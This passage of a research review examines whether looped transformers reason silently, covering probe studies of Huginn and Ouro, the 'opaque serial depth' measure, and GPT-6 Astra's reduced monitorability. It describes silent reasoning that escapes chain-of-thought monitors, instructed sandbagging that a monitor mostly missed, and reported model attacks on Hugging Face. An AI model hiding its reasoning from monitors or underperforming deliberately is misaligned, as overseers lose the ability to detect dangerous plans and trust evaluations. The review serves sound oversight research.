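For chains of stored facts, the output layer of Lam-Muir's model never revealed an intermediate entity, after any loop or for any chain length. Massoli and colleagues did recover the intermediate entities, in order, by training probes on the models that Kohli and colleagues released. These models were trained separately from Lam-Muir's, so the readout method may not fully explain the different results. Still, Lam-Muir's negative result doesn't establish that the model skipped the intermediate steps.

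Positive probe readings also need a patching test. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites earlier research that found probes can recover information a model doesn't need for its task.

### The dispute over Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known negative result in a language model. The paper tested Huginn-3.5B on questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions to give only the answer. Huginn runs two layers, then a four-layer block that was looped 16 times in this test, then two more layers. If it computed the sum first and then the product, the intermediate result (17) should become prominent in an early loop and the final answer (34) in a later one.

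Huginn answered only 19 percent of such questions correctly. Lu and colleagues selected 67 correct answers in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in the rankings during the first loops, and the final result ranked higher. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook it around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues left this reversal for later study. They found little evidence of a readable chain of reasoning.

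They used two readouts, the logit lens and the coda lens, which often disagreed. The coda lens runs the state through Huginn's two closing layers before the output layer. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens often produced digits and the coda lens almost never did. So when they compared intermediate and final results, they used each lens only at the layer where it worked best.

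The experiment also assumes that the two operations take place in different loops. A four-layer block might be able to do both an addition and a multiplication in the same loop, and a reading taken once per loop could then show both results appearing together. Lu and colleagues did not train probes or patch the state, and they say their results do not rule out hidden reasoning.

Huginn's accuracy figures are further evidence against a long hidden calculation. On school word problems without written reasoning, it scored 3.1 percent with four loops and 4.9 percent with 32. With written steps, it scored 24.9 percent. The additional loops did not replace written reasoning, but these scores don't show what the model does on the questions it can answer.

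Sesodia and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference from their own findings. The readout may be responsible, since the logit lens also missed most walks in their small models. The difference may also come from training. Huginn was trained with a new random number of loops at every training step, and the error signal was sent back through only the last eight. It therefore never had a fixed number of loops over which to spread the steps of a calculation, and ordinary text doesn't provide a correct answer for each step.

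Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried another readout. They estimated how small changes in a state affect a later layer, on average, and used this to translate the state before applying the output layer. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", they could read Tokyo in Huginn from loop 2 or 3 until loop 16. Each version of the lens worked only for the one or two loops before the layer it was fitted to. When they used too few versions, concepts seemed to accumulate over the loops, but the trend disappeared once they fitted a version for every loop.

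The lens revealed an intermediate step in Ouro. For a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and Italy in the second. In Huginn, Wang and Reid found almost no trace of Italy on a similar question, which the model answered incorrectly.

Wang and Reid also tested how Huginn uses its loops by changing the encoded prompt, which the model receives again in every loop. When they removed this input from loop 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon to the level of chance. When they replaced it with the input from a prompt that differed by one word, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the change at loop 12.

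On these prompts, a few loops were enough to reach a new answer, although they started from a state formed on a nearly identical question. Sixteen loops that mostly recompute an answer from the prompt are not sixteen dependent steps. The prompts are too simple to show how many dependent steps Huginn could take on a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues did not apply their growth test to Huginn or Ouro, because they would first have to separate the effect of problem length from the effects of tokenisation and prompt format.

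## What does a loop count say about how deeply a model has reasoned?

The answer matters to people who monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour. While an ordinary transformer computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can use a result from the last layer in a further calculation only by writing a token, which goes back in at the first layer. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text, which a person or another model can read.

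Looping weakens this limit. The block's last layer feeds its output back to the first layer as vectors that nobody can read directly, so a model with enough loops could carry out a long chain of steps and write only the answer.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue that serial reasoning matters more here than reasoning in general because some dangerous tasks, such as planning a rogue deployment inside an AI company, seem to require a model to develop a plan and revise it many times. If the model can do little of this silently, its plan should appear in the text it writes. They acknowledge that other harmful actions need little planning. A model that can reason silently may still write its thoughts down, but they expect it to lose that habit more easily.

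### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

This concern became a public dispute in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on an architectural technique that would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping, and the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

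Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him to Pachocki's post.

Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, goes further and states as fact that part of the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. None of these accounts gives a number of loops or layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has confirmed a limit on depth, but the evidence for the looping itself is press reports and the fact that he has not denied them.

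OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor. In the tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor (another AI model) examines records of Astra's work and judges, for example, whether a hint influenced an answer. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most text lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed at greater lengths, but remained clear in two of the test environments.

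Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain this increase. But it also found that the increase goes together with Astra's greater ability to answer without a chain of thought, and its statement about architecture does not cover that ability.

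OpenAI ran another test that is relevant to the argument about serial reasoning. It chose mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked Astra to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its text and its actions noticed every time. Astra still had to write down its work, at least for long calculations. The test could not measure how much Astra can do silently, because OpenAI had selected problems that require writing.

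Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and using more loops.

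Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that he also co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. How much his figure should reassure anyone depends on what is counted as "depth".

### The longest stretch without readable text

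Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a definition of the relevant quantity, which they call opaque serial depth. They treat a model's entire run, including every token it writes, as one circuit and mark some points as readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no readable point between its ends, measured in the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function.

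The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to the user. They suggest two criteria: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, and whether training shaped that information to resemble human writing.

Sheffield and colleagues turn the second criterion into a rule that an observer can apply before training begins. A model's written tokens count as readable if they meet three conditions:

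- Pretraining on material that humans understand, such as text or code, gave the tokens their initial meaning.
- Developers have not added new outputs without such a meaning, for example raw hidden states or invented symbols.
- Developers have not modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They call the resulting quantity NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Each gate in the circuit may compute any function from two 32-bit numbers to one 32-bit number. The circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates, a limit that rules out giant lookup tables.

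Under this rule, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has the same NLS depth as a single pass through the model at full context length, because every written token restarts the count. If the model fed its hidden state back into its first layer a thousand times without writing tokens, its NLS depth would be a thousand times that of one pass. Looping falls between these cases because it multiplies only the depth of the repeated part by the number of loops.

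### A worked example

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (the length of each token's vector), and S is the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms come from sums. A gate can add only two numbers at a time, but many gates can work at once, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

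The example model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The width and context are powers of two (2¹³ and 2¹⁷), which makes the rounds easy to count. The table uses the formula's assumptions that each attention head works with vectors of length 128 and that the feed-forward part is four times as wide as the rest of the model.

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add | Depth |
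|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Compare a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Mix values from the whole context | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combine the attention heads | 8,192 | 13 |
| Feed-forward part, first half | 8,192 | 13 |
| Feed-forward part, second half | 32,768 | 15 |
| Smaller operations, such as rescaling | | 8 |
| Total | | 86 |

If each layer has a depth of 86, a 60-layer model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the model runs all its layers twice before it writes a token, the depth is 10,320. If it repeats only 20 of the 60 layers, it evaluates 80 layers in total and the depth is 6,880.

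Other ways of enlarging the model add much less. Doubling the context adds 60 to the total, and doubling the width adds 240. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the depth of standard transformers will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A second loop through the whole model doubles the depth at once. They found no NLS depth above 17,000 among the open models that reason in text.

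In one design, the number of loops does not limit the depth. Language models store the keys and values for earlier tokens in a cache, so that later tokens can attend to them. Normally, a token in its first loop can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the same stage. But the developers of Huginn proposed letting different loops share one cache, so that a token in its first loop could use what an earlier token computed in its last loop. A hidden calculation could then continue from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so even a model with two loops could have a very large opaque depth.

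### How many reasoning steps fit into 5,160 operations?

At most 5,160 elementary operations can depend on one another in sequence, but these aren't steps that a person would recognise. In the example, following one edge of a graph takes an attention lookup, and most of the 86 operations in a layer go into adding up numbers.

The 60-layer model could follow up to 60 edges in a row if it did one lookup per layer, or 2⁶⁰ edges, far more than any prompt could list, if it did one round of pointer doubling per layer. Its NLS depth would be 5,160 in either case, and would still be 5,160 if the model finished its work in the third layer and left the result unchanged in the rest.

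Sheffield and colleagues consider a related case, in which some developers train a model to skip parts of its chain of thought by computing several written steps in one pass. This leaves NLS depth unchanged because the architecture stays the same. Packing more steps into a loop likewise changes what the model can do without writing out its steps, but doesn't change its NLS depth.

Loops and steps are only loosely connected. Suppose a model loops a block of four layers with the width and context of the example, so each loop has a depth of 4 × 86 = 344, not counting any layers before or after the block. Suppose also that it answers an eight-hop question correctly with 3, 4, 8 or 16 loops.

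| Loops | Limit on dependent operations | Ways to cover eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,032 | Pointer doubling; or a serial walk of 3, 3 and 2 hops |
| 4 | 1,376 | Two hops per loop; or one loop to prepare the edges and three of doubling |
| 8 | 2,752 | One hop per loop; or two hops per loop and four idle loops |
| 16 | 5,504 | One hop every two loops; or one hop per loop and eight idle loops |

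A model that solves the task in three loops cannot be taking only one hop per loop, but it is not necessarily using doubling, because a four-layer block has room for three lookups in a row in each loop.

We can also conclude from the second column that the model's block performed at most 1,032 operations in sequence during three loops, whatever algorithm it used. Measuring when the answer settles can tighten this limit for a particular question. If the output layer gives the final answer from loop 5 of 16 onward, five loops were enough for that question, and the relevant limit is 1,720 operations instead of 5,504.

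A correct eight-hop answer shows only that the computation had a serial depth of at least three. The answer depends on eight edges, and each gate takes only two inputs, so combining all eight requires at least three levels of gates if each edge fits into one 32-bit number. The architecture with three loops allows a depth of 1,032.

Both models solved the same question, and the additional loops in the 16-loop model may have done nothing, so the loop counts don't show that it reasoned twice as deeply as the eight-loop model. Dividing hops by loops is also an unreliable measure of depth, because it gives only an average and assumes that the model took those hops at all.

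Loop counts from different models can be compared only when the block sizes are also known. The designs of Sesodia and colleagues with 16, 8 and 4 loops each evaluate 32 layers, so at equal width and context they have the same NLS depth.

A high loop count would be stronger evidence of deep reasoning if the problem's steps could not be combined compactly. Even then, the model could take several steps per loop, and nobody has proved how many loops such a problem requires at a given length.

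Pachocki's statement about Astra can be read in the same way. Outsiders don't know GPT-4's shape, but if it matched the 60-layer example, a factor of two would allow Astra an NLS depth of up to 10,320. Two passes through 60 layers would fit this limit, and so would a single pass through 120 different layers. The statement therefore limits how much depth looping could have added, but outsiders can't tell from it how many loops Astra runs or how many steps it takes in each.

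Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may also understate how much deeper Astra is than OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If those models had two thirds of GPT-4's depth, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be three times as deep as they were. Sheffield and colleagues therefore consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as earlier OpenAI models. They say that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that greater depth could be a significant part of it.

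### Where the depth count can mislead

Published depths are upper limits, each calculated from one circuit that the researchers could write down. For Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reached 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues reached 1,954. (Their short formula gives 1,976.)

The large difference comes from what a gate may do and how tightly the researchers packed the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count multiplying an input by its weight, adding two such products and applying a function to the sum as separate operations. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate do all three. They also fit two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number, which saves a round in many of the sums.

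Two careful counts of the same model differ by a factor of 2.3, more than the factor of two in Pachocki's statement. A ratio between models is meaningful only if the same method produced both numbers. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, putting equal effort into tightening both limits.

A long chain of operations may also work on too little data to do any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it cannot plan anything.

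Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They reply that a developer could justify leaving such a procedure out by disclosing only a few facts about it, such as how much computation it uses. Gates that accept more than 32 bits could also perform the whole procedure in one operation, although other parts of the definition would have to change. They would prefer a measure that gives more weight to paths with more computation, but have not developed one.

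Models such as Kimi-K3, which gains depth from layers that carry a running state from one token to the next, are harder to judge. Sheffield and colleagues think this depth is somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. They expect NLS depth to be a decent guide to how concerning a looped model is, but they offer no experiment that relates the two.

The rule about readable tokens is deliberately lenient as well. If reinforcement learning makes a model's chain of thought garbled, the tokens still count as readable and the model's NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to remain legible, but decided against it because a developer could not know the result before training, and because the requirement would encourage companies to train the text to look clear, which could make it less honest. They present depth as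 a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that even if each written token is readable, the sequence of tokens need not explain the algorithm that connects them. They warn that the theory permits circuits no engineer would build, and suggest that practical decisions should consider only circuits that experts find reasonable.

### How long a task can a model do without writing?

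A different approach is to test what a model can do when it must answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's no-chain-of-thought time horizon.

Such a test detects improvements that a depth count misses. A model that has learned to pack more steps into each layer, or to combine steps in parallel, will solve longer tasks with the same architecture. The test also comes closer to measuring how much a model could accomplish before it writes anything, which is what a monitor needs to know.

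OpenAI reports in the system card that the UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post from September 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. It reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks from the existing Think Fast test suite, including puzzles, science questions and programming. On ten of the benchmarks, Astra answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly. This made the horizon hard to estimate, because the suite had too few tasks long enough for Astra to fail. The researchers tried three ways of handling the 31 benchmarks with short answers.

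| Benchmarks used | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones of 2 to 96 hours with no correct answers | 19 minutes |
| Only those on which Astra's success still varied | 9 minutes |

For the second method, the researchers give an interval from eight minutes to one hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

A commenter objected that the imaginary benchmarks largely determine the upper end of this interval. Given the data shown, they would not be surprised if Astra solved 60 percent of tasks that take people two to four hours. They preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes.

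The researchers replied that the fitted curve is uninformative without longer tasks, and that Astra already fails many short tasks, so it would presumably fail longer versions. Adding three imaginary benchmarks, of 32, 64 and 128 hours, gave a middle estimate of 60 minutes and an interval from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. They acknowledged that the method is not very principled and that the suite needs longer tasks. Their reply makes a horizon of many hours less likely, but the exact figure still depends on results they assumed.

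Horizons also differ greatly between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and 2.6 hours on a benchmark that involves detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions. Human time is a poor measure of serial depth in both cases. A long record takes a person hours to read, but a transformer can attend to all of it at once. A number puzzle may be quick for a person but require many steps that depend on earlier ones.

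One of the benchmarks resembles the graph walks in the looped-model experiments. Its questions require chains of up to ten lookups, and Astra answered all 1,000 correctly, whereas the earlier model GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. This is a clear gain in silent multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that Astra loops. For ten hops, a serial walk with one lookup per layer needs ten layers and doubling needs four rounds, so an ordinary model with several dozen layers would have enough layers for either.

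A horizon can also grow with almost no change in serial depth. When the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77 percent. The extra tokens give the model more positions for parallel computation, but they do not let it send a result from its last layer back to its first. Under the NLS formula, a longer prompt adds at most a few operations per layer. The instructions that accompany the count may also have changed how Astra approached the questions, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

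Depth and horizon therefore need not grow together. The institute's estimate of the horizon rose by a factor of 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while Sheffield and colleagues think depth could have increased two- or threefold. Greater depth might still explain the whole improvement, because a modest increase could bring many problems within reach at once. But the improvement might not come from looping, since better training could have taught Astra to use its layers more efficiently. Telling these explanations apart would require two models that were trained the same way and differ only in the number of loops.

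Sheffield and colleagues welcome tests of this kind but give two reasons for not defining opaque depth by them. A developer cannot know the results before training, when it chooses the architecture. There is also no standard way to get a model's best performance without a chain of thought. Extensive training on similar tasks may give the model new abilities, while prompting alone may not bring out its full ability, and the model may deliberately perform badly.

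Astra could fail a test deliberately. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, and the time-horizon researchers report no sign that it held back in their tests. But a model's measured horizon reflects only how it performed under the test conditions, so its actual ability could be greater.
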